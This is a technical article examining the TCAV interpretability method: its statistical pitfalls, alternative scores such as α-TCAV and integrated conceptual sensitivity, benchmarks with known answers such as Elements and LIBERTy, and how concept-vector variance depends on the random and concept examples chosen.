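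People who use TCAV usually test more than one concept. Testing 20 concepts at five layers takes 100 tests, and at a significance threshold of 0.05, about five would pass even if no concept had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0005. Kim and colleagues divided theirs by two. Nicolson and colleagues lowered theirs to 0.01, which would still produce about one false positive in this example. Schrouff and colleagues corrected for all the layers and concepts they tested, which is safer when searching a large set of results for interesting ones.

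The test has a further weakness that correcting for multiple tests does not remove. Kim and colleagues reasoned that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores from run to run. However, all the CAVs for a concept are trained on the same concept images, and this alone makes them point in similar directions. Even if those images were a meaningless collection, the CAVs would share its peculiarities, and their mean score could differ significantly from the null score. The random vectors don't share images in this way, so they are not a like-for-like comparison.

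### Layers with only linear operations after them

The weakness is easiest to calculate at a layer where TCAV breaks down for another reason. After the last block of layers in ResNet-50, the network only averages each of the 2,048 feature maps over its 49 positions, multiplies the averages by weights, and adds the results. A feature map is the grid of activations that one of the layer's detectors produces across the picture. Both operations are linear, so the zebra logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

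logit = u · a + c

The gradient is u for every picture, because an activation in a map with weight w always has a gradient of w/49. The concept sensitivity is therefore u · v for every zebra photograph, so each CAV scores exactly 1 if u · v is positive and exactly 0 otherwise.

Averaging over many CAVs hides the fact that each one scores either 0 or 1. If 24 out of 30 CAVs score 1 and the other six score 0, the mean is 0.8, which looks like an ordinary TCAV score. But it gives the share of CAVs with a positive sensitivity, and doesn't describe how the response varies between zebras. Nicolson and colleagues therefore leave out the last convolutional layer of both networks they study. An earlier layer with few non-linear operations after it might behave almost the same way, so it is worth checking whether individual CAVs score near 0 or 1 before interpreting their mean.

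The sensitivity itself is more informative here than at any other layer. Because the rest of the network is linear, the rate holds for steps of any size, so u · v gives the exact effect of adding or subtracting one unit of the CAV. The score degenerates because TCAV records only whether this number is positive, then averages over images that all have the same result.

Suppose someone treats 50 random pictures as a concept and tests them at this layer with difference-of-means CAVs and random sets of 50. Each CAV scores 0 or 1, and the mean score over many runs depends on how far the average of the chosen pictures happens to lie from the overall average along u. If the averages of such sets follow a normal distribution, every mean score from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With 30 CAVs in each group, roughly 40% of these meaningless concepts would pass Welch's test at p below 0.01. With 500, more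 than 80% would, because a test with that many CAVs can detect even a small departure from 0.5.

The rates would differ at a layer where gradients vary between pictures, but the shared concept images would still cause false positives. Checking accuracy on held-out pictures guards against these better, because a vector for a meaningless concept can't classify new pictures better than chance. Schrouff and colleagues turn this check into a formal test. They resample the data 100 times, and each time fit ten more CAVs with the concept and comparison labels shuffled. They accept a concept only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled CAVs classify held-out examples as well as the real ones do. It makes more sense to run the t-test after a check like this than to rely on the t-test alone.

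### Scores that keep magnitude

The simplest alternative to counting signs is to add up the sensitivities. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation for a software library that explains PyTorch models, gives a magnitude score alongside the usual one:

magnitude score = (sum of positive sensitivities) / (sum of all sensitivities, ignoring signs)

For the five zebras, the magnitude score is 1.31/1.93, or 0.68. Changing the sensitivity of 0.01 to −0.01 lowers the score only to 0.67. But one unusual photograph can dominate it. If the first sensitivity were 9 instead of 0.9, the magnitude score would rise to 0.94, while the share of positive sensitivities would stay at 0.6.

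The sign and magnitude scores can also rank results differently. In Captum's sample output for one layer, a concept's sign scores are 0.62 against one alternative and 0.64 against another, but its magnitude scores are 0.77 and 0.66, so which comparison favours the concept more depends on the score used.

Schnoor and colleagues propose a compromise called α-TCAV. It replaces the 0 or 1 that each input contributes to the score with Φ(αS), where S is the input's sensitivity and Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A large positive sensitivity still counts as almost 1 and a large negative one as almost 0, but a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. The parameter α sets how steep the curve is. The score approaches ordinary TCAV as α grows and 0.5 as α shrinks toward zero.

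With α set to 10 for illustration, all four measures can be compared on the five zebras:

| Measure | Third sensitivity 0.01 | Third sensitivity −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Share positive (TCAV) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mean sensitivity | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| Magnitude score | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| α-TCAV, α = 10 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

In practice, Schnoor and colleagues recommend dividing each image's sensitivity by its standard deviation, estimated from how much the CAV would vary with different examples. Under their statistical assumptions, one choice of steepness then makes each vote equal the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. An image with a gradient of zero gets a vote of one half, so no response no longer counts as a negative response.

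This is a better way of counting signs, but it still doesn't measure importance. In the example, the sensitivities of 0.4 and 0.9 both count as almost exactly 1. "Grass" and "dimples" could still get the same score for golf balls if the signs of all their sensitivities were certain.

### Explaining a single image

A class-wide score can't explain why a network mistook one particular zebra for a horse. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives two reasons to be cautious about using that photograph's sensitivity instead. Gradients in very deep networks are noisy, so sensitivities for individual images tend to be unstable. These sensitivities also measure how much the output would change, not how much the concept contributed to it.

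Schrouff and colleagues had addressed the second problem in 2021 by combining TCAV with integrated gradients, a method that follows the output along a path instead of measuring its slope at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline a′, such as the activations for a black image, to the activations a of the image in question. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × [average of g · v along the path]

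An image's ICS is the product of two factors. The first is how far the image lies from the baseline in the direction of the concept. The second is the ordinary concept sensitivity, averaged over the path from the baseline to the image. The score for a class is the mean ICS of its images, rather than the share of images with a positive value.

The baseline determines what question ICS answers. One option is to subtract some amount λ of the concept from the image, so that a′ = a − λv. The first factor is then λ, the second is the total change in the output divided by λ, and the product is

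ICS = h(a) − h(a − λv)

ICS measures the effect of removing an amount λ of the concept's direction from the activations, which TCAV doesn't measure. In the network whose output stops changing once a picture has enough stripes, the concept sensitivity is zero, but ICS is 5 if λ is large enough to remove the stripes. ICS is reliable only if the CAV represents the concept well, and it requires choosing λ, which TCAV doesn't.

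With a fixed baseline such as a black image, ICS measures how much the image's position along the striped–plain line contributed to the output, but it doesn't show which direction along that line increases the output. This is because reversing the CAV, so that it points from striped to plain, changes the sign of both factors and leaves their product the same. To find the direction, a user has to look at the two factors separately or choose a baseline that removes the concept.

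Visual-TCAV, by De Santis and colleagues, departs further from the original formula. It works on convolutional layers and also shows where in a picture the network detects the concept. They compute a difference-of-means CAV and average it over all positions, leaving one weight per feature map. They then multiply each map by its weight and add the results to get a concept map, which is bright where the layer's activations match the concept. They scale its values to between 0 and 1, using the concept examples and random images as reference points.

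They then use integrated gradients, starting from activations of zero, to divide the class's logit among the individual activations. After discarding negative contributions, they rescale the rest so that the total is 1 for the class whose logit gained most over the baseline, and less for other classes. The concept's attribution combines these pieces:

attribution = sum over positions of [concept map × sum over feature maps of (CAV weight × contribution)]

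An activation counts towards "striped" only if it contributed to the class, belongs to a feature map associated with stripes, and lies in a part of the image where the layer detects stripes. De Santis and colleagues average the attributions over many images, for example 200 zebra images, to get a result for the whole class. This takes 5 to 30 minutes for seven layers on a desktop computer, depending on the network.

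Here the CAV selects activations instead of giving a direction to move in. A picture with no detectable stripes therefore gets an attribution of zero, even if adding stripes would raise its zebra logit. The method also drops negative CAV weights and negative contributions, so it can't show that a concept counts against a class. An attribution near zero could mean that the concept is absent, is irrelevant to the class or counts against it, and a user would need TCAV or a direct test to tell which. De Santis and colleagues also warn against adding up the attributions of different concepts, since "car" and "wheel" may draw on the same activations.

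## Whether the score tracks what the network uses: tests with known answers

Nobody knows in advance how much an ordinary classifier relies on stripes, so there is usually nothing to check a TCAV score against. Researchers have therefore made datasets in which an accurate network has to use certain concepts and gains nothing from others. If TCAV works, the concepts the network has to use should score high and the useless ones should not.

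A concept can have a high sensitivity score because it tends to occur together with something else that the network uses, and this causes most of the problems in these tests. The score therefore doesn't always show whether the network uses the concept for its prediction, which is the usual interpretation and the one Schnoor and colleagues give.

### Captions written on the pictures

Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind with the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that they also used to test saliency maps. A picture of a cab, for example, had the word "cab" at the bottom. They trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. At a noise level of 0, every caption matched its picture. At 0.3, each correct caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, such as "rabbit".

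The researchers estimated whether each network had relied on the pictures or the captions by measuring its accuracy on pictures without captions. Accuracy should be high if the network had relied on the pictures and low if it had relied on the captions. For each class, they fitted one CAV to the pictures and another to the captions. For the caption CAV, they used images in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

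For cabs, the networks were accurate without captions at every noise level, and the picture concept scored high throughout. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and the picture concept's score rose with it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scores closely match the truth, but they show this in a graph and don't quantify it.

The cucumber result is more convincing than the cab result because the score changed when the network's behaviour did. A method that always gave the picture a high score would have passed the cab test. Even for cucumbers, the known answer is only approximate, because it is inferred from accuracy on images without captions. A network that had learned both the picture and the caption could classify those images accurately and still rely on the caption when there was one. Pictures and captions also look very different, so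 their CAVs should be easier to separate than those of two concepts that often occur together.

The saliency-map experiment, in which online workers did barely better than guessing, used the same networks. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of map, all on a single network trained with either perfectly reliable or completely unreliable captions. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other did not. This is a fair criticism of the maps, but the workers saw no TCAV scores, so the experiment can't show that people would have understood those any better.

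### Plausible results without an answer key

Kim and colleagues also ran TCAV on the image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3. The concept "red" mattered for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had labels for gender or race. TCAV quantified the link between ping-pong balls and race, which other researchers had already noticed.

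The plausibility of these results is weak evidence for them, because nobody knows the right answer. Photographs of dogsleds usually contain snow as well as dogs, and the husky photographs that define the concept may too. A high score for "Siberian husky" could therefore reflect dogs, snow or both. The findings on gender and race don't show on their own what the network responds to, but they are good reasons to investigate further, for example by editing pictures of aprons and checking whether the prediction changes.

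The network that grades diabetic eye disease is a slightly better test, because doctors know which signs go with which grade. The grades run from 0, for no disease, to 4. For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use scored high and one they don't use scored low. For the mild grade, aneurysms scored unexpectedly high, which Kim and colleagues link to the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

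A high score for the mild grade is weak evidence that aneurysms cause the error. It means that more aneurysms would raise the mild logit, which by itself would make the network more likely to get these cases right. Aneurysms would cause the error only if they raised the moderate logit by more, and the score for the mild grade doesn't measure their effect on that logit.

A small experiment in the paper's appendix shows that a TCAV score doesn't just restate the network's prediction. Kim and colleagues altered an image of random noise and a photograph of something other than a zebra until the network classified both as zebras with near certainty. The scores for these images had a different distribution from those for real zebras. The experiment doesn't establish how well TCAV identifies the concepts behind a prediction.

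### Elements: a dataset with the answer built in

Nicolson and colleagues drew their own pictures for a dataset called Elements, which they designed to show whether a network represents a concept, whether it uses that concept, and how it represents concepts that occur together. An earlier benchmark used photographs of scenes with objects pasted in, but Nicolson and colleagues argue that real photographs make it hard to establish how each concept relates to each class.

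Each picture is 256 pixels square and contains four objects. Every object has a colour, a shape and a texture, and varies in size, brightness and position. The simple version has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (spots, stripes and solid). Each combination of two or three concepts, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted red squares", is a class, which makes 69 classes. A picture can belong to several classes.

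To recognise the class "striped triangles", the network has to find stripes and a triangle in the same object. A picture with a striped square and a spotted triangle does not belong to the class. On a version of this task with more colours and shapes, a small network with six convolutional layers classified new pictures with 99.98% accuracy. When every combination is equally common, colour doesn't help predict whether an object is a striped triangle, so a network this accurate can't be relying on it.

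For "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers, which is the correct result. The other concepts should score low or fail the significance test. A low score is reasonable for a concept such as "circle", since a circle can't be a triangle.

This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish a concept the network uses from one it only contains. Classifiers could easily detect the colours at every layer, yet no colour scored high for this class. But the result varies by class and layer, since some Elements scores point in opposite directions at different layers.

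### When only triangles are red

Nicolson and colleagues then changed which objects could be red, trained a new network on each version of the dataset, and measured the cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle":

| Rule for the dataset | Similarity of "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|
| Any shape can be any colour | No positive association |
| Only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be blue or green | Small and positive |
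| Only triangles can be red, and all triangles are red | Close to that of two CAVs for the same concept |

They call this entanglement. By their definition, a CAV for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if pictures of triangles always lie further along it than other pictures. In practice, the activations overlap too much to meet this definition, so they compared the distributions. When any shape could be any colour, pictures of triangles lay no further along the "red" vector than random pictures did, but in the other two versions the triangles lay further along it. This is unavoidable if all triangles are red and nothing else is, because "red" and "triangle" then describe the same objects.

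In the version where triangles can also be blue or green, "red" now scored high for the class "striped triangles", alongside "striped" and "triangle". Of 5,000 test pictures, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network missed none of them. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red, and that the association between the vectors makes the score misleading.

But the absence of errors shows only that the network doesn't *need* red. Every red object in this dataset is a triangle, so redness identifies a triangle as reliably as three corners do. A network could respond to either feature and still classify every picture correctly, and the high score for "red" would then be right. A direct test would be to show the network a striped red square, which the dataset never contains, and see whether the logit for "striped triangles" rises.

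The choice of examples makes the result even harder to interpret. Each picture in the set for "red" contained four red objects, in shapes and textures that occur in the dataset. If only triangles can be red, every object in these pictures is a red triangle. A vector from random pictures to these examples will also point towards triangles, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. The test therefore doesn't show whether the association between red and triangles comes from the network or from the example pictures. In either case, a user couldn't detect the association from the score alone.

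The small overlap between the vectors can easily produce a high score. Suppose the CAV for "red" consists of 0.9 of a pure red direction and 0.1 of a pure triangle direction. Suppose also that the logit doesn't respond to red at all but rises at a rate of 2 per unit of triangle. The sensitivity is then

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

If this holds for every picture in the class, "red" gets the maximum score of 1. Reducing the overlap to 0.01 would make the sensitivity ten times smaller but leave the score unchanged, because TCAV uses only the sign of the sensitivity. Irrelevant concepts are the most vulnerable to this, since they have no effect of their own to outweigh the one that comes from the overlap.

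### Errors from the classifier

A classifier can produce a concept vector that overlaps with the gradient even when the concept's true direction does not. Pahde and colleagues tested this on a model with two activations and a gradient of (1, −1). The concept's true direction is (1, 1), so the correct sensitivity is 1 − 1 = 0. The difference of means gave zero however they rotated the unrelated variation in the data, but the classifier's vector gave a sensitivity that changed with the rotation. If that vector tilts only slightly, to (1.2, 0.8) for instance, the sensitivity becomes 0.4. Because the model is linear, every input has this same positive sensitivity, so the TCAV score is 1 for a concept that has no effect on the output.

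Their cartoon birds, whose classes each have one defining part, produced the opposite error. For birds defined by their wings, the classifier's vector for VGG16 contained enough noise to make the sensitivity negative, although the network could identify these birds only by the wing. In ResNet-18 every kind of CAV got the best possible result, but the concepts were not well localised in the pictures, so a correct score does not guarantee that the vector represents the right concept.

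### Concepts that exclude each other

The CAVs for "red", "green" and "blue" had negative cosine similarities with one another. Nicolson and colleagues suggest the network has learned that an object can have only one colour, so its direction for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green".

Simple geometry predicts the same pattern without any such learning. The random pictures contain all three colours, so their average activations should lie somewhere between the averages for red, green and blue. If the three colours are equally far apart and the random average is at the centre, the difference-of-means vectors point from the centre to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The angle between any two is 120 degrees, and the cosine is −0.5. For k equally spaced colours it is

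−1 / (k − 1)

or −0.2 for six colours. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative similarities in the version with six colours, and report that the average in each group of concepts roughly corresponds to the number of concepts in it. The formula is only a guide to their results, but it suggests that much of the effect comes from comparing each colour with a mixture of all of them.

So a low score for "red" on the class "blue squares" doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned to treat red as evidence against the class. A step towards "red" also moves away from "blue", and the loss of blue alone could lower the logit.

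The similarities between concepts are less clear-cut in ordinary photographs. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the concepts closest to "field" were "grass" and "earth". Those closest to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", and many of the hedge pictures also showed a path or road. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the similarities with the relationships one would expect, and they also apply this check to a melanoma classifier. A user can use the check to identify scores to doubt, but it can't separate the effects of two entangled concepts.

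### Stripes on the left, stripes on the right

A CAV can also depend on where a concept appears. At a convolutional layer it has an entry for every feature map at every position. To see which positions matter, Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of the CAV at each one:

spatial norm at a position = √(sum of the squared entries at that position)

If the entries at one position are 3 and −4, their norm is 5. Their average, −0.5, would make the position look unimportant, even though both entries could add to the sensitivity if the corresponding gradient entries were positive and negative, respectively. Where the norm is close to zero, the gradient at that position contributes almost nothing to the sensitivity, and so to the TCAV score.

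With ordinary examples of a concept, the norms averaged over many CAVs were even across the picture. The norms of individual CAVs for "striped" in the ResNet-50 were uneven, in a pattern that changed with the random set, so a single CAV can give more weight to some part of the picture by chance.

The researchers then fitted vectors to examples with the concept in only one place. The vectors for red objects on the left or right had their largest norms on the matching side. In photographs of stripes, where they couldn't move the objects, they covered either the middle or the edges in grey, and the norms were again largest in the part left visible. They also fitted vectors to Elements pictures with stripes on one side. Pictures with stripes on the left and pictures with stripes on the right lay at different points along these vectors.

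This shows only that the layer contains the location and that a CAV can pick it up. To test whether the output depends on location, Nicolson and colleagues added classes defined by position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the TCAV scores for "striped left" and "triangle left" were high, while those for "striped right" and "triangle right" often didn't differ significantly from the null score.

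This comes closer to a test of dependence than the red-triangle test because the concept and the class stay the same, only the location changes, and the labels determine which location should matter. The word "often" leaves room for exceptions, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no effect.

The ordinary "striped" vector also scored high for "striped triangles on the left". This is reasonable, because the vector represents stripes anywhere, including on the left. But someone who tested only that vector would conclude that stripes matter without learning that stripes on the right don't count.

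The researchers repeated the test on a ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network that doesn't rely on convolutions. Scores differed between left and right in both, though much less in the transformer, a result they describe as preliminary. In the ImageNet network, location could even change the direction of the answer. For the class "anemone fish", at least one concept scored above the null score with one part of the picture visible and below it with the other, and nobody knows which answer is right.

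### Benchmarks that change the concept

Another way to check a score is to change the concept, run the network again and see how the output changes. This directly measures how much the output depends on the concept, and it also works when nobody designed the classes.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports such a test for image networks, using concepts that an algorithm finds by breaking a layer's activations into recurring patterns. The test removes the highest-ranked concepts and records how the class's logit changes. A better ranking should make the logit fall faster. The logit fell faster when concepts were ranked by their Sobol index, the share of the output's variation that comes from varying that concept, than when they were ranked by TCAV score. The result held for several other ways of breaking up the activations.

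TCAV was likely to do worse in this comparison because removing a concept tests the size of its effect, which the TCAV score ignores. The Sobol index also has an advantage because calculating it involves varying the amount of each concept, which is close to what the test does. Still, the TCAV score is a poor way to choose which concept to remove first.

A network's accuracy can't replace tests like this one. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines models that measure how far a trained network's activations lie along a set of concept vectors, then predict the class from those measurements alone. Such a model becomes more accurate as it gets more vectors, even when the vectors are random. The paper therefore tests the vectors on Elements, where researchers can compare each one with the true concept.

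For language models, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built *LIBERTy*, a benchmark of artificial texts that include interviews with nurses about violence at work and patients' descriptions of their symptoms. They specified in advance how the concepts affect one another, then had a language model write a text for each set of concept values. To measure the effect of a nurse's age, for example, they changed the age, let the change affect any concepts that depend on it, and had the writing model rewrite the interview with everything else fixed. The effect is the difference between the tested model's predictions for the two texts.

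They didn't test the TCAV score by itself. They combined TCAV with ConceptShap, a method that divides credit for a model's performance among concepts. These are the three most important concepts in the two cases for which they list its results, beside those from the most accurate method in the benchmark, which looks for a similar text with the changed concept and compares the model's predictions:

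| Source of the ranking | Violence at work (Qwen-2.5) | Disease (DeBERTa-v3) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effects | Gender, department, age | Light sensitivity, facial pain, dizziness |
| Comparison with a similar text | Gender, seniority, age | Light sensitivity, dizziness, facial pain |
| ConceptShap with TCAV | Gender, race, seniority | Dizziness, nasal congestion, weakness |

ConceptShap with TCAV found one of the three concepts in each case, about as many as picking three of the eight at random would find on average. This is a poor result, but two lists are too few to judge a method by, and the problem could lie with either ConceptShap or TCAV.

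The measured effects also include more than TCAV is meant to measure. In the benchmark's third dataset, on job applications, gender affects a candidate's rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Changing the gender in a text can therefore change those concepts too. The measured effect includes all these changes, whereas a step along a "gender" vector is supposed to change only gender. Toker and colleagues designed their datasets so that researchers can also estimate direct effects, which would be a fairer standard for TCAV.

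## How scores change with the examples chosen

TCAV can give different scores for the same network, layer, class and concept when users fit the CAV to different pictures. Part of this variation is noise from drawing a limited number of random images, and more computation can reduce that noise. The rest depends on where the pictures come from and whether someone has altered them, which more computation doesn't address. Both kinds occur within a single layer, so a user has to allow for them before concluding that the score differs between two layers.

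### Noise from the random set

Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) measured this noise early on in *Adversarial TCAV*. They adapted VGG16 to 20 ImageNet classes and fitted a vector for "cat's tail" at one layer with 50 random seeds. They used each vector to pick out test photographs of two kinds of cat. The share of cat photographs found ranged from 18% to 86%, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

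Their set-up probably exaggerates the problem. They describe their comparison examples as random tensors (arrays of random numbers), whereas most users now use ordinary photographs. They fitted a perceptron, a classifier that stops adjusting once it has separated the two sets, so it can settle on many different boundaries. They also measured how well the vectors retrieved pictures, which is different from the TCAV score.

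To fix this, they altered the inputs to push the two sets further apart and averaged the weights of ten classifiers. The standard deviation fell from 20.85 to 6.4 points. Averaging could explain most of that fall, because the mean of ten independent vectors has a tenth of the variance, and 20.85 divided by √10 is 6.6. The share of cats found also rose, from 52% to 81% on average. However, altering the inputs makes the network more confident in whatever class it already predicts, so the vector may have shifted from representing tails towards representing cats.

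### How quickly the vector settles

Kim and colleagues had advised users to repeat TCAV and average the scores, but they had no theory of how many runs or random images were enough. Wenkmann and Garreau developed such a theory in 2026. They kept the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, N, grow without limit. This matches how people use the method, since labelled concept images are scarce and random ones are easy to get.

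Their main theorem is about logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It rests on four assumptions:

- Random examples lie on every side of the average concept example in activation space.
- The classifier's constant term falls in step with the growing number of random examples.
- The fitted vector approaches one fixed vector as N grows.
- Extremely large activations are rare among the random examples.

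Call the vector fitted with N random examples v_N and the vector it approaches v_∞. The theorem states that, as N grows,

√N (v_N − v_∞) → a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ

Because the covariance Σ doesn't depend on N, the error in the vector follows a bell curve with a variance of about Σ/N when N is large. Ten times as many random images reduce the variance to a tenth, and the typical error, its square root, to about a third. This result depends heavily on the third assumption, that the vector settles as N grows, since the theorem proves only how fast it settles.

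For the difference of means, the result is simpler and holds for any N. The concept mean is fixed, so only the mean of the N random examples varies. Because those examples are independent, the variance of their mean is the variance of one example divided by N. Wenkmann and Garreau derive the same rate for the hinge loss used in SVMs and for concept activation regions.

They tested the theory with N between 10 and 300. At each value they fitted 50 CAVs to different random sets, added up the variances of all the entries in the vector, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The experiments covered four kinds of data:

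| Data | Models | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | ResNet-50 and others | Striped, zigzagged, dotted |
| Census records | A small network that predicts income | Male, female |
| Film reviews | A BERT-based classifier and SmolLM2, a small language model | Positive, negative and neutral adjectives |
| Images with text | CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 | Striped, zigzagged, dotted |

They conclude that the variance falls approximately as 1/N throughout. The curves they fitted to their own measurements support this much better for some methods than for others. Each curve has the form a/N + b, where b is a part of the variance that more random examples don't remove. At the second of ResNet-50's four groups of layers, the curves give these values:

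| Method | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21 times |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7 times |
| SVM (hinge loss) | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6 times |

A pure 1/N decline would reduce the variance by a factor of 30. The variance of the difference-of-means vector falls by close to that much, but the variance of the SVM's vector barely falls. One reason may be that the theorem describes what happens as N approaches infinity, and 300 images are few for a layer with 100,000 activations or more. Randomness in training the classifier could also contribute. Either way, the 1/N rule is unreliable for SVMs at ordinary sample sizes.

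Other choices also affect the noise. In the income network, a stronger penalty on the weights made the vector more stable, and how the researchers rescaled the activations strongly affected the variance of the sensitivities. The random starting point of the fitting made almost no difference.

### Why the score can keep varying

Because the gradients stay fixed, the variance of each concept sensitivity also falls as 1/N. But Wenkmann and Garreau found that in many of their experiments the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off, even while the vector was still becoming more stable.

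They blame borderline points, their term for inputs with a sensitivity at or near zero. Suppose the standard deviation of each sensitivity is 1 with one random image and 1/√N with N images, so it is 0.1 with 100. If a zebra photograph's sensitivity converges to 0.4 as images are added, it will almost never have the wrong sign at 100 images. If it converges to 0.01, it will have the wrong sign 46% of the time at 100 images, and still 16% of the time at 10,000.

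Strictly, a photograph's sensitivity keeps changing sign as N grows only if it converges to exactly zero. Otherwise it eventually stops, but this can take far more images than anyone uses, so in practice the variance looks constant.

Borderline photographs matter more because they all share one CAV, so the directional derivatives of photographs with similar gradients tend to change sign together. Suppose 40 of 200 zebra photographs are borderline. If each changed sign independently, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.016. If all 40 changed together, the score would jump by 0.2 and its standard deviation would be 0.1.

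The score's standard deviation levels off at very different values. At the same ResNet-50 layer, the fitted curves for logistic regression imply that it falls from 0.07 with 10 random images to 0.04 with 300. For the income network with an SVM, it levels off between 0.23 and 0.31, depending on the layer and concept, so a user could easily get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

Borderline inputs may not explain the whole plateau. With the difference of means, it nearly disappears in five of the six layers for which Wenkmann and Garreau give fitted curves, even though the networks and inputs are the same. With the SVM, variation levels off at a high value in the vectors as well as in the scores, so part of the variation in the scores probably comes from the continuing variation in the vectors.

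α-TCAV should also help, because it doesn't jump when a sensitivity changes sign. As long as α stays fixed, a small change in the vector can cause only a small change in the score, so the variance of the score falls at the same rate as that of the vector.

### Many small random sets or one large one

Averaging scores over several runs reduces variance even when using larger random sets doesn't. If s independent runs each give a score with variance σ², the mean score has variance σ²/s. A user with a limited supply of random images therefore has to balance the number of runs against the size of each random set.

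Suppose there are R images, divided into s sets of N = R/s, and a single run has variance a/N + b. The variance of the mean score is then

(a/N + b)/s = a/R + b/s

The first term depends only on the total number of images, so it doesn't matter how the user divides them. The second term is the plateau, and it shrinks with every additional run. Using the curve for logistic regression at the same ResNet-50 layer, 2,000 random images give roughly these results:

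| Runs | Random images per run | Standard deviation of the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.012 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.005 |

The first row extends the curve well beyond the 300 images it was based on. But Wenkmann and Garreau also divided 2,000 images in different ways, measured the results directly, and found that the variance fell as the number of runs rose. Each doubling of the number of runs makes the computation take about 1.5 times as long.

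Very small sets have a drawback that the standard deviation doesn't show, so the last row is less good than it looks. Suppose every photograph in a class settles at a sensitivity of 0.4, again with a standard deviation of 1 for a single random image. The correct score is 1. Sets of 50 give an average of almost exactly 1, but with sets of 10 each photograph has the wrong sign about 10% of the time, so the average is 0.90. Noise in the vectors pulls strong scores towards 0.5, and averaging over more runs makes the result more stable but doesn't remove this bias. Forty sets of 50 would be a sensible choice here.

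Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with modest random sets for a stable score. They recommend the difference of means with as many random images as possible for a stable vector, such as one used to repair a network that relies on timestamps. Using the difference of means for both can meet both goals, because the average of 40 such vectors from separate sets of 50 random images exactly equals the vector from all 2,000 images.

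The scarce concept pictures set a limit on all of this. If someone else collected 50 different striped pictures, their vector would differ even with unlimited random images. For the difference of means, when both sets are random samples and single pictures vary equally in each, the total variance is proportional to

1/n + 1/N

where n is the number of concept pictures. With n at 50, raising N from 50 to 5,000 only halves the total. The theorem leaves this source of variation out because it treats the concept pictures as fixed. In separate experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau varied n and found that more concept pictures generally made the vectors and sensitivities more stable, though the scores followed less reliably. They add that a large concept set can still be a poor one if its pictures don't represent the concept.

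### Pictures from a different collection

The vector varies less from sample to sample as the samples get larger, but it still depends on the collection they come from. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this with a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They fitted vectors for 32 concepts, such as "chair", "sofa" and "road", at the layer just before the output. They did this once with ADE20k, a collection of about 20,000 labelled pictures, and once with Pascal, which has about 10,000.

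On average, the classifiers gave a higher total to a picture with the concept than to one without it 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees. The most similar pair, for "ceiling", reached 0.27. The vectors for "sofa" were just past perpendicular, even though both classifiers were right over 90% of the time.

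Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the images. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A vector for an object can reflect whatever usually surrounds that object, which differs between the two collections.

The type of classifier may exaggerate the disagreement. The experiment used logistic regression, and unrelated variation can tilt a classifier's vector, as in the brightness example. Two collections with different kinds of unrelated variation could therefore give different vectors even if a chair changes the activations identically in both. Repeating the experiment with the difference of means would show how much of the disagreement remains. Fitting two vectors to separate halves of ADE20k would show how much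 of it is noise.

The experiment also compares vectors, not TCAV scores. Only linear operations follow this layer, so each vector gives a class a score of exactly 0 or 1. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, two vectors 85 degrees apart would give opposite scores 47% of the time, almost as often as unrelated vectors. But real gradients aren't random, and the gradient for "living room" might well lie close enough to both "sofa" vectors for the scores to agree. The result gives strong reason to doubt that a score from one collection would hold for another, but it doesn't show how often scores change.

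Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing pictures similar to the network's training data. They also describe how to check the similarity by retraining only the network's final layer on the new pictures to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network's predictions matched the original's on 76% of ADE20k pictures and 64% of Pascal pictures, so ADE20k seems closer to this network's training data. The advice is sound but can be hard to follow, because few large collections have concept labels.

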